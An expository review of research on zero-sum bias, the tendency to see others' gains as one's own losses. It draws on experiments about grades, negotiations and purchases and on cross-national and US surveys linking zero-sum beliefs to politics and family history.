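# Zero-sum bias: seeing others' gains as one's own losses

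## What zero-sum bias is and where it may come from

Zero-sum bias is the tendency to judge that one party's gain must be another's loss when it need not be. *Zero-sum bias* (Meegan, 2010) introduced the term with an example from home. Two children share a sliced apple, and each protests that the other got more. Telling them that there are eleven more apples in the kitchen does not help. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in opinions about trade, immigration, company profits, college grades and romantic love, all covered in a review, *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (Davidai and Tepper, 2023). They disagree about where it comes from, and in some of these cases the people who think this way are not obviously wrong.

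"Zero-sum" is a term from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A situation is zero-sum if the parties' gains and losses add up to the same total in every possible outcome, so anything one party gains, the others must lose. If the total is higher in some outcomes than in others, the situation is positive-sum.

Suppose a seller values a bicycle at 60 and a buyer values it at 100. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. The price cancels when these gains are added, so the total is 40 whatever *p* is.

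| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sale at 65 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Sale at 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Sale at 95 | 35 | 5 | 40 |

Trading is therefore positive-sum, since it leaves the buyer and seller better off by 40 in total. But setting the price is zero-sum: raising it from 80 to 95 takes 15 from the buyer and gives it to the seller. Both are part of the same short conversation, and a buyer who focuses only on the price may walk away from a sale that would have left both people better off.

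A higher total does not guarantee that everybody gains. If the buyer pays 110, the total gain is still 40, but the seller gains 50 and the buyer loses 10. Meegan similarly warns that past trades that benefited both countries do not show that a newly proposed trade agreement will, so its advocates have to argue for it on its own merits.

Whether a situation is zero-sum depends partly on how much of it one includes. Andrews Fearon, Götz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Zero-sum mindset and its discontents* that a tennis match has one winner and one loser, yet both players get exercise. They think purely zero-sum situations are rare and mostly appear when somebody defines the situation narrowly.

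A zero-sum *belief* is the belief that a situation, or life in general, is zero-sum, whether or not it is. It is a zero-sum *bias* only if the situation is not zero-sum. To show a bias, a researcher therefore needs a situation whose outcomes are known well enough to add up the gains and losses, and a standard for how someone who understood the situation would answer. People's answers must then be more zero-sum than that standard. This is why Meegan ran his experiments at a university that forbids instructors to ration high grades.

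Many survey questions cannot meet this requirement. For example, Davidai and Tepper reproduce an item about whether a rise in one person's status means a fall in another's, and people who agree with it are right if "status" means rank.

### When one party's gain really is another's loss

The clearest zero-sum situations involve prizes that can't be divided, such as an elected seat or a single job vacancy. Land in a particular place is similar, because when one family acquires a field, there is one fewer for everyone else. Positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than other people do, are also zero-sum. Rank is a pure example, because only one person can be first.

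The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it succinctly, and its meaning has drifted. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) argues that Hirsch had a broader class in mind: scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all, at least without a loss of quality. Examples include Old Master paintings, suburban land, leadership jobs and access to the seashore. A person might want seashore access without caring how it compares with what the neighbors have.

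When three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three best-qualified applicants. If every applicant studies for an extra year, there are still three jobs. Hirsch called such competition a zero-sum game, but Tyssedal accepts this only as a rough description. The supply may be only nearly fixed (a suburb can usually take a few more houses), and the contest is often worse than zero-sum, because the competitors spend time and money on it without enlarging the prize. By the adding-up test, that waste gives the applicants something to bargain over. They cannot create a fourth job, but they would all be better off if deciding who gets the three took less time and money.

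Education is a mixed case. Hirsch's son Donald, writing in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, observes that wider schooling can raise productivity across a whole economy, so education is not zero-sum. But it also filters candidates for the best jobs, and to that extent one person's extra qualification pushes others down the queue for them.

Hirsch also thought that the problem gets worse as a society gets richer, because once growth has met people's basic needs, they want more of the things that growth cannot increase the supply of. If he was right, growth could make accurate zero-sum beliefs more common.

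People can also make the opposite mistake of overlooking a real rivalry, which Stefan Schubert discusses in the essay *Positive sum-bias*. His main example is grade inflation. A generous grade seems to help one student and harm nobody, but it slightly lowers every other student's chance of a good job or degree place, and Schubert thinks these small harms add up to roughly the size of the gain. His other example is a donor who gives to one charity and forgets that the money can no longer go to another. That example is zero-sum only in dollars. If one charity does more good per dollar, the choice affects the total good done, which is a large part of why forgetting the alternative matters.

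Meegan and Schubert both use grades as an example, one to illustrate zero-sum bias and the other to illustrate its reverse. The two examples don't really conflict. A university can give as many high grades as students earn, so one student's A takes nothing away from the others in the course, but employers have a limited number of desirable jobs to offer. A student who resents a classmate's A may therefore be right about the job market even if they are wrong about the course, so researchers have to specify which of the two they are asking about.

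Schubert gives examples of positive-sum bias but doesn't measure how common it is. His advice to work out the logic of each situation seems sound however common the bias is, because a general push toward seeing mutual gains would correct some errors and create others.

### Where zero-sum beliefs may come from

The anthropologist George Foster gave an influential account in *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good* (1965), drawing mainly on fieldwork in Tzintzuntzan, a village in the Mexican state of Michoacán. He proposed that peasants behave as if all good things, including land, wealth, health, love and honor, exist in a fixed quantity that nobody in the village can increase. On this view, a family in a closed village can get ahead only at the expense of others. Any visible success then threatens everyone, because nobody can be sure who has lost by it.

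Foster inferred this from villagers' behavior, asking what assumption would make each habit sensible, because no villager ever told him so. Potters who had learned a new technique from a neighbor insisted that they had thought of it themselves, which Foster read as a refusal to admit taking something that belonged to another. Families generally concealed good fortune unless it came from outside the village. Men who came home with wages from seasonal work in the United States met little criticism, and villagers who found a wealthy patron elsewhere made a point of advertising it.

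That exception is probably the best evidence in the paper. People who simply envied success would not care whether money was made in the village or brought into it, but people who believed the village had a fixed total would. The weakness is that Foster built the principle from much the same behavior he then used it to explain, and he concedes that the method involves a good deal of art.

Foster writes that a peasant who sees wealth this way is "usually very near the truth." Land was short, techniques had barely changed in centuries, and extra work added little to what a village produced. The villagers went wrong when they applied the same reasoning to things that are not in fixed supply. For instance, Foster reports a belief across much of Latin America that the body never replaces lost blood, and that a donor therefore stays weaker for life.

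Foster's account predicts that zero-sum beliefs depend on people's opportunities. If villagers find that initiative is rewarded and that their neighbors will not punish them for it, the old outlook should fade. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) tested Foster's idea on American survey data in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*. They add that outlooks formed under scarcity can persist after the scarcity has gone, which they call cultural mismatch.

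In *Folk Economics*, the economist Paul Rubin (2003) argues that people with no training in economics think about who gets what and hardly at all about how trade and prices change the amount there is to get. They treat even the number of jobs as fixed. Rubin calls their ideas "folk economics" and traces them to ancestors who lived with little specialization, investment or growth. In a *Washington Post* op-ed that Econlib (2007) quoted, he called the ancestors' world "essentially static" and therefore zero-sum. He compares economics to reading, which people have to learn, unlike speech, which every child picks up. So zero-sum intuitions should turn up in all societies without anyone teaching them, and training in economics should weaken them.

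Rubin describes his evidence as indirect. He found that a large collection of psychological research on how people learn about the economy never mentions that prices guide production. He also cites surveys in which the American public was much gloomier about the economy than economists were. Both findings are weak evidence of zero-sum thinking. Rubin acknowledges that the omission may reflect the training of the psychologists who wrote the chapters, and a person can be pessimistic about the economy without believing that its size is fixed.

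A rival evolutionary account takes a nearly opposite view of the past. In an article reprinted in Boyer's *How People Think about the Economy* (2021), Pascal Boyer and Michael Bang Petersen argue that exchange among foragers was often positive-sum. Hunters shared large game, for example, to insure one another against bad luck. In this account, the zero-sum part of ancestral life was rivalry between coalitions, and people now think of nations as coalitions. Boyer and Petersen therefore make a more specific prediction than Rubin does. Americans should readily believe that China's prosperity hurts the United States but find it much less plausible that development in Vermont hurts Texas. They should also worry less about trade with an ally than about the same trade with a rival.

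Meegan himself conjectures that the bias arose because our ancestors competed within their own groups for mates, food and high positions. This explanation fits his student subjects better than the coalition account does, since classmates are not a rival group.

All these evolutionary accounts describe a trait that everyone inherited, which does not by itself explain why some people hold zero-sum beliefs and others do not, or why, as Davidai and Tepper note, zero-sum beliefs about trade rise and fall over the years. They also note that people are less inclined to think one side loses when goods are bartered than when they are bought with money, even though barter is closer to ancestral exchange. This seems a bigger problem for Rubin than for Boyer and Petersen, who would expect people to understand simple exchange fairly well. Davidai and Tepper look for more immediate causes, chiefly threat,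 perceived scarcity and a lack of deliberation, though they think evolution may have supplied the default that these conditions bring out.

People may also learn zero-sum beliefs from their surroundings. Bendixen (2019), in *Sense or non-sense?*, criticizes Boyer and Petersen for relying on universal features of the mind and neglecting social learning, such as copying the majority or the successful. If learning is the main source, zero-sum beliefs should differ between cultures and generations according to how competitive life has been, and people could carry them into settings where they no longer apply. The beliefs might also sustain themselves. Andrews Fearon and colleagues suggest that people who expect a zero-sum world cooperate less, and so help produce the scarcity they expected. Foster's villagers, who avoided joint projects for fear of being exploited, may have done this.

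Meegan leans toward an evolutionary explanation but writes that his experiments provide "insufficient evidence" that zero-sum thinking is an evolved adaptation. They measured only people's judgments, and showing that something is an adaptation also takes other kinds of evidence. He also suggests that learning could explain his results, since the students had grown up competing with their peers for a limited number of good careers and may have come to treat everything at school as scarce. He suggests that both explanations could be true if all humans share a mental shortcut but use it to different degrees depending on the person, culture and situation. That is plausible but hard to refute, because it fits the evidence whether people think alike or differ. A test would need to include people raised where classmates are not rivals, which a study of students at a single Canadian university could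 not do.

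## What experiments show about grades, negotiations and exchanges

### Predicting a classmate's grade

Meegan ran three experiments with students at the University of Guelph in Canada. The students read about a course in which 20 people take turns giving a presentation for a grade. They saw a chart of the first 19 grades and chose the most likely grade for the last presenter: A, B, C, D or F.

Guelph does not let instructors limit the number of high grades, so a run of them should slightly raise the last presenter's expected grade, because it suggests that the instructor marks generously. A student who thinks the high grades are running out will predict a lower grade instead.

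Meegan's paper has graphs and test statistics but no table of counts. The counts can still be calculated. Because the two groups in each experiment were the same size, the chi-square statistic for a grade equals the square of the difference between the two groups' counts, divided by the sum of those counts. For D in the first experiment, the sum was 55 and the statistic was 30.56, so the counts differed by 41 and were 48 and 7. The table gives the calculated counts for all three experiments.

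| Experiment | What students saw | A or B | C | D or F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly high grades | 139 (50%) | 73 (26%) | 66 (24%) |
| 1 | Symmetrical spread | 201 (72%) | 65 (23%) | 12 (4%) |
| 2 | Mostly low grades | 84 (55%) | 47 (31%) | 23 (15%) |
| 2 | Symmetrical spread | 108 (70%) | 40 (26%) | 6 (4%) |
| 3 | Mostly high grades, no reminder | 87 (47%) | 56 (30%) | 41 (22%) |
| 3 | Mostly high grades, with reminder | 109 (59%) | 61 (33%) | 14 (8%) |

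Of the 278 students in Experiment 1 who saw a chart of mostly high grades, 66 predicted a D or an F, compared with 12 of the 278 who saw a symmetrical spread. The chart of high grades pushed roughly one student in five toward a very low prediction, though half of the students who saw it still predicted an A or a B.

Experiment 3 (368 participants) tested a remedy. All the students saw mostly high grades, and half also read the university's grading policy and an explanation that assignments are not competitions for a limited number of A's. This cut the D and F predictions from 41 to 14 out of 184. Reading this was also close to being told the correct answer, so some students may have changed their answer without thinking differently about grades.

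The gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads, could also explain the low predictions. Students who expect grades to balance out would predict a low grade after many high ones, whatever the grading policy. But they should also predict a high grade after many low ones, and Experiment 2 (308 participants) found no sign of that. Students who saw mostly low grades predicted fewer A's and B's than the control group and more D's and F's, although only the difference for D was statistically significant. This is good evidence against a simple gambler's fallacy, which also doesn't explain why a reminder about the grading policy would help.

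Students may also know from experience that a class in which everyone gets an A is rare. Meegan concedes this and says it could justify some wariness. It would be a reason to doubt that the last presenter will get an A, but hardly a reason to predict a D or an F, and most of the increase was in predicted Ds and Fs. Experiment 2 does less to rule out this explanation, because students might believe that instructors worry about giving too many high grades but not too many low ones, and so expect a correction only after high grades. That would be a belief in informal rationing, which might be accurate for some instructors despite the policy.

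In the recovered counts, students were more pessimistic after seeing either lopsided chart than after seeing the symmetrical one. Meegan reads the response to low grades as a sensible inference that the instructor is harsh, but students may instead expect worse grades in any course whose results look odd. If so, part of the effect in Experiment 1 has nothing to do with zero-sum thinking. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since D and F predictions rose by 19 percentage points after high grades and by only 11 after low ones.

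People seem to follow the real payoffs when someone explains them. Burleigh and Meegan, in *Risky prospects and risk aversion tendencies*, asked 234 Americans to imagine being a student near the top of a class, with a classmate who wanted to borrow their lecture notes. Some read that the instructor graded on a curve, with only ten high grades for 100 students, and others read that each grade depended only on the student's own score. Under the curve, participants were less willing to help a classmate ranked just above them than one ranked far below. Without the curve, the classmate's rank made no significant difference. A follow-up with 180 people added a classmate of unknown rank. Under the curve, average willingness to help this classmate fell between the averages for the other two, but only because some participants were very willing and others were not willing at all.

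This and the effect of the reminder suggest that people fall back on zero-sum thinking mainly when they have to guess the rules.

### The fixed-pie assumption in negotiations

Negotiators know what they want themselves but have to guess how much the other side cares about each issue. Many make the fixed-pie assumption, which is that the other side's interests are directly opposed to their own on every issue. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, trace the idea to 1983 work by Max Bazerman and Margaret Neale.

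Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating over a car's delivery date and financing. The earliest delivery is worth 40 points to the buyer and the cheapest financing 10. For the seller, the latest delivery is worth 10 points and the most expensive financing 40. Terms in between give each side a proportional share of those points.

| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 25 | 25 | 50 |
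| Early delivery, expensive financing | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Late delivery, cheap financing | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Buyer gets their way on both | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Seller gets their way on both | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The buyer and seller want opposite things on both issues, but if each gives way on the issue they care about less, both get 15 points more than they would by meeting halfway. A buyer who makes the fixed-pie assumption won't see this, because they will think the seller's points mirror their own, with 40 for late delivery and 10 for expensive financing. They will therefore think that the trade in the second row gives the seller only 10 points, and that every possible deal adds up to 50.

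Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, measured the fixed-pie assumption by asking negotiators to guess the other side's payoffs. Drake (1995) describes the procedure in *To Err is Human*. The 180 participants negotiated the sale of a car, with four issues to settle (financing, delivery date, color and tax rate) and five options for each. Two issues were worth more to one side and two were worth more to the other. Negotiators estimated their opponent's payoff for every option at the start, after five minutes and at the end. If a seller could earn between zero and $4,000 on financing, guessing that the buyer's payoffs ran from $4,000 down to zero in the same steps counted as a fixed-pie assumption.

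Thompson and Hastie report that most negotiators began with this assumption, and Drake reports that nearly all did. Many then realized they were wrong, mostly within the first few minutes. Those who realized it early earned more than those who realized it late. In a companion chapter, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), Thompson and Hastie conclude that a novice's mistaken beliefs need not do much harm if the novice discovers the mistake soon enough.

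A mirror-image guess at the start may be reasonable, since a negotiator has no information yet and has to guess something. The costly mistake is to keep bargaining without checking it. It is hard to say how much of the difference in earnings came from the learning itself, because nobody assigned negotiators to learn early or late. The early learners may have been better negotiators or had more talkative partners.

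Some negotiators even miss an issue on which both sides want the same thing. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes an exercise in which Leigh Thompson included two such issues among eight. On at least one of the two, 39% of pairs failed to settle on the outcome both preferred. Negotiators who did settle on it often believed they had beaten the other side. Missing a shared preference is more clearly an error than the mirror-image guess, because it lasted through a whole negotiation in which either person could have asked what the other wanted. Thompson and Hastie found that this error was apparently unrelated to the mistake about priorities.

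The fixed-pie assumption may also make people suspicious of any offer from an opponent. Bazerman cites a 1990 study by Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger that asked people about an arms reduction proposal. When the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it strongly favored the Soviet Union. When the interviewer implied that it came from President Reagan, only 27% thought it favored the Soviet side. Some of this suspicion is reasonable, because Gorbachev was unlikely to propose something that hurt his own country. The zero-sum mistake is to conclude that a proposal must be bad for the United States because it is good for the Soviet Union. Bazerman quotes a congressman, Floyd Spence, who reasoned this way about the SALT arms treaties.

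Bazerman mostly advises negotiators to get information by asking questions, revealing a little about their own priorities, and making several different offers at once that are equally good for themselves. In the car example, the buyer could offer two packages that are each worth 30 points to them. One has the most expensive financing and a delivery date three-quarters of the way from the latest to the earliest. The other has the cheapest financing and a delivery date in the middle of that range. The seller would get 42.5 points from the first package and 5 from the second, and the buyer would learn from the seller's choice where a trade is possible.

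How strongly people assume a fixed pie seems to depend on the setting. Davidai and Tepper report that negotiators are more prone to this assumption when they expect a competitive counterpart than a warm one. Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020), in *The “fixed” pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, argue that people entering negotiations with several parties assume a fixed pie less strongly than people negotiating in pairs. Drake expected negotiators with a collectivist outlook to make the mistake less often than individualists. Culture had an effect, but it was no stronger than that of other features of the negotiation.

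People also tend to overestimate how zero-sum other people's thinking is, according to *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025), which reports 12 studies with 2,615 participants. If expecting a competitive counterpart encourages zero-sum beliefs, two fairly cooperative people could end up competing when neither wanted to.

### Who gains from a purchase

Most purchases involve much less bargaining. Somebody sees a shirt for $30 and buys it. Economists would say that both the buyer and the seller gain, as they did in the bicycle sale, unless one cheats or coerces the other. In *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018) asked whether other people agree.

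Researchers recruited 100 people online and kept the 86 who answered check questions correctly. Participants read descriptions of 12 exchanges: four purchases of goods, four of services and four barters. One read, "Sally goes to Tony's clothing store. She pays Tony $30 for a shirt." Participants then rated how much better or worse off each person was after the exchange, from −5 to 5.

Johnson and colleagues report that 88% of participants judged at least one exchange to have no total benefit, meaning the two ratings added up to zero or less. Each participant had 12 chances to give such an answer, so the 88% figure makes these answers seem more common than they were. On average, participants gave them for about 1.5 of the eight purchases and 2.1 of the four barters.

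On average, participants thought the buyer ended up worse off in 2.54 of the eight purchases and the seller in 0.49. The supplement to the researchers' later journal article, *Win–Win Denial* (2021), gives results for each item. For a $33,000 Toyota, 52% of participants thought both sides gained, and 40% thought the seller gained and the buyer lost. For a massage, the figures were 67% and 17%.

When asked about barters, people often answered that neither trader was better or worse off afterward. This answer denies a mutual gain, but it doesn't imply that one trader gained at the other's expense, so it is zero-sum thinking only in a loose sense.

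Johnson and colleagues suggest that people are intuitive mercantilists, after the old economic doctrine that equated wealth with gold. People who see money as worth more than the things it buys would think that the seller gains at the buyer's expense, and that swapping goods such as hamburgers benefits no one. To test this, the researchers described what buyers paid in hours of work instead of dollars. When separate groups read the two versions, the average number of purchases in which the buyer seemed to lose fell from 2.53 to 1.98 out of eight, but the drop was not statistically significant. *Win–Win Denial* reports a clearer effect when the same people saw both versions.

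Giving a reason for the purchase made more difference. Some participants read that Sally bought the shirt because she loves Taylor Swift, who once wore one like it, while others read only that she bought it because she wanted it. The share of people who judged that at least one exchange produced no total benefit fell from 88% without reasons to 41% with the detailed reasons and 39% with the empty ones. The empty reason should have added nothing, since Sally's purchase already implied that she wanted the shirt. Johnson and colleagues conclude that people often don't stop to consider the buyer's point of view. However, these percentages come from separately recruited samples, and *Win–Win Denial* reports a smaller effect when the same participants saw exchanges with and without reasons.

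People who say that the buyer lost may not be mistaken, because the story leaves out how much Sally likes the shirt. Guelph's grading policy gave a firmer standard for judging answers. Participants might also take "better off" to mean "richer." To check this, the researchers asked how much each person "benefited," and the number of purchases in which the buyer seemed to lose fell by about half, to an average of 1.21 out of eight. The seller still seemed to lose far less often, at 0.35.

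A stricter check gave participants a broad definition of "better off" that included pleasure and convenience, and excluded anyone who failed a quiz on it. For some purchases, participants first said whether the buyer preferred the item or the money, and the analysis kept only people who always chose the item. Even so, they then said the buyer was worse off in about a quarter of these purchases, compared with about 40% when nobody had asked them about preferences. This is not quite a contradiction, because people can want things that are bad for them, but it is the best evidence that many of the "worse off" answers are errors.

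Another variation, which put participants in the buyer's place ("You go to Tony's clothing store"), points the other way. Participants reported losses about as often as they did for Sally. The researchers take this to mean that people judge Sally's purchase by their own tastes. But the result also suggests that the method partly measures whether participants would want a $30 shirt that, unlike real customers, they never chose to buy.

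The results only weakly support the earlier prediction that training in economics should weaken zero-sum intuitions. Across 1,188 participants in all versions of the experiment, people who rated their knowledge of economics higher denied gains slightly less often. The number of economics courses they had taken made no significant difference, and business and economics majors, most of them in business, denied gains somewhat more often.

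A later experiment by other researchers also found that people tend to see sellers as the winners. Jauernig and Brea Martínez-Collado (2026), in *Losers and winners*, asked 105 Americans about ordinary purchases and about contested ones such as kidneys, surrogacy and sex work. For ordinary purchases, participants thought that the seller gained and the buyer lost 23% of the time, and the reverse only 3% of the time. They saw the buyer as the winner more often than the seller in only two cases, kidneys and warehouse labor. The labor result is hard to reconcile with the mercantilist explanation, because the worker, as the seller, receives the money.

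### Others' gains and one's own

Johnson's participants were mostly judging strangers. Roberts and Davidai (2022), in *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs*, found that when people judge a situation that involves themselves, they are more likely to believe that others gain at their expense than that they gain at others' expense. The pattern appeared in international relations, negotiations, party politics and workplace hierarchies. An American might agree that a stronger Chinese economy means a weaker American one, but doubt that a stronger American economy means a weaker Chinese one.

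In a zero-sum situation, both statements would have to be true, so researchers can spot an inconsistent zero-sum belief without knowing how the two economies affect each other. Believing only one of the statements isn't always irrational. A shopkeeper can reasonably believe that a shoplifter gains at the shop's expense and that the shop's own profits cost the shoplifter nothing. That is a belief in exploitation, not a zero-sum view of the world. But if two rival parties each believe that the other gains at their expense and that they never gain at the other's, at least one of them is wrong.

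Davidai and Tepper attribute the pattern largely to threat. They report that feeling threatened by political opponents or immigrants makes people more likely to believe that these groups gain at their expense, whether or not the threat is real. People are also more likely to believe that the powerful gain at the expense of the weak than the reverse. Meegan offers a similar explanation for why his students reacted in a zero-sum way to other people's high grades but not to their low ones. Someone who really is competing for a limited supply has more reason to watch for others' gains than for their losses.

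Some apparent zero-sum thinking may reflect what people want rather than what they believe. Meegan cites a 1978 experiment by Marilynn Brewer and Madelyn Silver, in which participants chose rewards for a member of their own group and a member of another group. They favored options that put their own member further ahead, even when another option would have paid both members more. Meegan calls this an irrational aversion to the other group's gains. But participants could see all the payoffs, so they may have understood that both could gain and cared more about winning, in which case correcting their beliefs would not change their choice.

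### How often people make the mistake

Experiments are well suited to finding causes and, where the right answer is known, errors. Meegan assigned students to the reminder at random, so he can conclude that it changed their predictions. Experiments are less suited to measuring how often people make such errors in daily life, because that depends on the situations people encounter, and in an experiment the researcher chooses those. The share of people who thought that both sides gained was 21 percentage points higher for a massage than for a bar of chocolate, so the overall figure depends on which purchases were included. Negotiation exercises contain a hidden trade by design. Bazerman thinks that only a small percentage of real negotiations are purely about dividing a fixed amount, which would make the fixed-pie assumption wrong most of the time, but he offers this as a judgment, without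 a count.

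## What surveys show about who holds zero-sum beliefs

Surveys reach many more people than experiments do, and they can link zero-sum beliefs to income, politics and family history. But they can rarely show that a belief is a bias, because few of their questions have a known right answer.

### The BZSG scale

The Belief in a Zero-Sum Game (BZSG) scale measures the general belief that one person's gain is another's loss. Respondents rate their agreement with eight statements, such as "If someone gets richer it means that someone else gets poorer" and "Life is like a tennis game—a person wins only when others lose." Różycka-Tran, Boski and Wojciszke used the scale in a 2015 study of 6,138 people in 37 countries.

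*A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game* (Różycka-Tran, Alessandri and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the 37-nation study, which found that people with higher scores tended to trust others less, have lower self-esteem and think of themselves as poorer than other people. Scores were also higher in lower-income countries and in collectivist ones, where people expect their relatives or group to look after them in return for loyalty.

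It is unclear whether zero-sum belief lowers trust or low trust produces the belief. A blog review of the study, *Belief in a Zero-Sum Game by Różycka-Tran, Boski & Wojciszke*, suggests that low trust may come first. It also notes that some fairly rich places, including Taiwan and Singapore, scored high.

The 2018 follow-up covered 11,368 students in 43 countries. On a scale from 1 to 7, country averages ranged from 2.89 in the Czech Republic to 4.34 in Taiwan. Only ten countries averaged above the midpoint of 4, so in most countries the typical student leaned toward disagreeing with zero-sum statements. About 8% of the variation in the underlying belief was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Scores were again higher in poorer and more collectivist countries. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the follow-up lists 5,158 of its participants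 as coming from the 2015 study.

A country's average also depends a lot on which students answer. In *A Warrior Society*, Różycka-Tran, Jurek and colleagues (2019) gave a 6-point version of the scale to 5,520 students in 30 countries. Converted to seven points, their Czech average is 2.86, almost the same as in the 43-nation study. But Ukraine's is 3.53 instead of 4.16, and that of the United States is 3.80 instead of 3.30. These differences are large compared with the 1.45-point range across all 43 countries, so a ranking of individual countries probably doesn't mean much. The 2019 study also found higher scores in countries with more military spending and weaker civil liberties. A country in a real conflict with its neighbors might have high scores, high military spending and weak civil liberties.

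If the scale measures how people approach others, high scorers should compete harder. Jin, Romano and colleagues tested this in *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* (2025), with 3,371 people playing for real money. In each round, two players received ten units each and chose how many to spend trying to take the other's money. Whoever spent more took whatever the other had left, and both lost what they had spent. The pair would have done best by spending nothing, but players spent 64% of their money on average.

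BZSG scores did not help predict which societies or individuals spent more. The researchers were testing whether the scale improved on predictions from honor values, such as the importance of defending a family's reputation, so their result does not strictly rule out a link between the scale and competition. A strong link seems unlikely, though, because honor values predicted spending only weakly and so could not have masked much of one. The players also knew the exact payoffs, and a general belief about life may matter more when people have to guess the rules, as Meegan's students did.

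### A survey of 20,400 Americans

The most detailed evidence comes from Chinoy and colleagues, who circulated their study as a working paper in 2023 and published it in the *American Economic Review* in March 2026. They surveyed about 20,400 US residents online between October 2020 and July 2023. The sample was broadly similar to the population in age, gender, race, state and income. Respondents rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with four statements:

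- **Ethnicity:** if one ethnic group in the United States becomes richer, this generally comes at the expense of other groups.
- **Citizenship:** if people without American citizenship do better economically, this generally comes at the expense of citizens.
- **Trade:** if one country makes more money from international trade, the other country generally makes less.
- **Income:** if one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of others.

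People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. The researchers combined the answers by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures the most variation in the answers. They rescaled this average to run from 0 to 1 and used it as their zero-sum index. The weights were similar, and a plain average gives nearly identical results. The mean score was 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

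Younger people, Black respondents and people with household incomes under $25,000 scored higher on zero-sum beliefs on average. Democrats scored somewhat higher than Republicans, but the two parties' scores overlapped heavily.

People who scored higher on zero-sum thinking were more likely to support redistribution from rich to poor, affirmative action for women and Black Americans, and limits on immigration. Neither party's platform combines these positions, but they fit together if people want to correct or prevent what they see as harm. In their view, taxing the rich returns some of what the rich gained at the expense of the poor, and limiting immigration prevents immigrants from gaining at the expense of citizens.

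Some of this association may come from overlap between the questions. A person who dislikes immigration might agree with the citizenship statement for that reason alone, and someone who wants to tax the rich has a motive to say that the rich profited at others' expense. Chinoy and colleagues recalculated the index for each policy, leaving out the statement most similar to it. The table shows the expected difference in policy attitudes, also on a 0-to-1 scale, between two otherwise similar people with the lowest and highest possible index scores.

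| Policy attitude and group | All four statements | Most similar statement dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution, household income under $25,000 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Redistribution, household income over $100,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Concern about racial inequality, White respondents | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Opposition to immigration, no immigrant parents or grandparents | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Across the whole sample, dropping the similar statement roughly halved the associations, but they remained statistically significant. This is decent evidence that the index measures something more general than opinions about each policy. The associations are also modest, because hardly any two people differ by the full length of the index. For two people one standard deviation apart, the differences would be about a fifth of those in the table.

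Self-interest doesn't explain the pattern well. The link between zero-sum beliefs and support for redistribution was stronger among people with high incomes, who would pay for it, and the link with support for gender equality was stronger among men. The associations also held when the researchers accounted for party, education, trust and the belief that success depends on luck more than effort.

The index is most informative about people who disagree with their own party. Democrats with high scores were more opposed to immigration than other Democrats, and Republicans with high scores were more favorable to redistribution than other Republicans. Democrats in the top quarter of scores were also more likely than other Democrats to have voted for Donald Trump in 2016. Among Republicans, the index did not predict voting for Trump.

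### Left, right and group status

Whether the left or the right seems more zero-sum depends on the topic. In the American survey, Democrats agreed more with the statements about ethnicity, trade and income, and Republicans agreed more with the one about citizenship. Davidai and Ongis had already examined this question in *The Politics of Zero-Sum Thinking* (2019). Davidai and Tepper report in their review that conservatives are more likely to think that immigrants gain at the expense of people born in the country, and less likely to think that higher business profits will inevitably hurt wages.

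A survey about immigration alone would make conservatives look like the zero-sum thinkers, and a survey about profits alone would do the same to liberals. This is a good reason to ask about several topics, as Chinoy and colleagues did, but the average still depends on which topics researchers choose. Chinoy and colleagues used one statement about citizenship and three on which Democrats scored higher, and a different mix could shrink or reverse the gap between the parties.

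In *Zero-sum social identity, not zero-sum economic beliefs, explain voting preference*, Khan, Hei and colleagues found a similar split in a survey about the 2024 US presidential election. Republicans agreed more than Democrats with zero-sum statements about social groups, but the parties did not differ significantly on economic ones. The study had only 125 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference on the economic statements.

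According to Chinoy and colleagues, Norton and Sommers (2011) found that White respondents seem to treat racism as zero-sum. When they thought bias against Black people had fallen, they thought bias against White people had risen. Other studies have found that zero-sum beliefs about race and gender are more common among White people and men, especially those who feel their own group faces discrimination.

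This seems to conflict with the American survey, in which Black respondents had the highest average index score of any racial group. The results probably differ because the studies measure different beliefs. Norton and Sommers asked about a specific rivalry in which White respondents might feel they were losing ground, while the index covers ethnic groups, trade and income classes in general. Similarly, Davidai and Tepper report that perceived discrimination against men strengthened men's belief that women gain at men's expense, but not their general belief that society is zero-sum.

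### Family history

Chinoy and colleagues also asked respondents about their parents and grandparents, looking for experiences that might teach people whether one person's success leaves others worse off.

To measure how far families had moved up or down over three generations, the researchers asked how respondents' household income compared with that of other American families, from far below average to far above. They asked the same about the households in which the respondent, the respondent's father and the paternal grandfather grew up. Each step up from parents to respondent went with an index score about 0.02 lower, and upward moves in earlier generations went with similarly lower scores. Downward moves had no clear association with the score, which is puzzling if people simply generalize from their family's fortunes.

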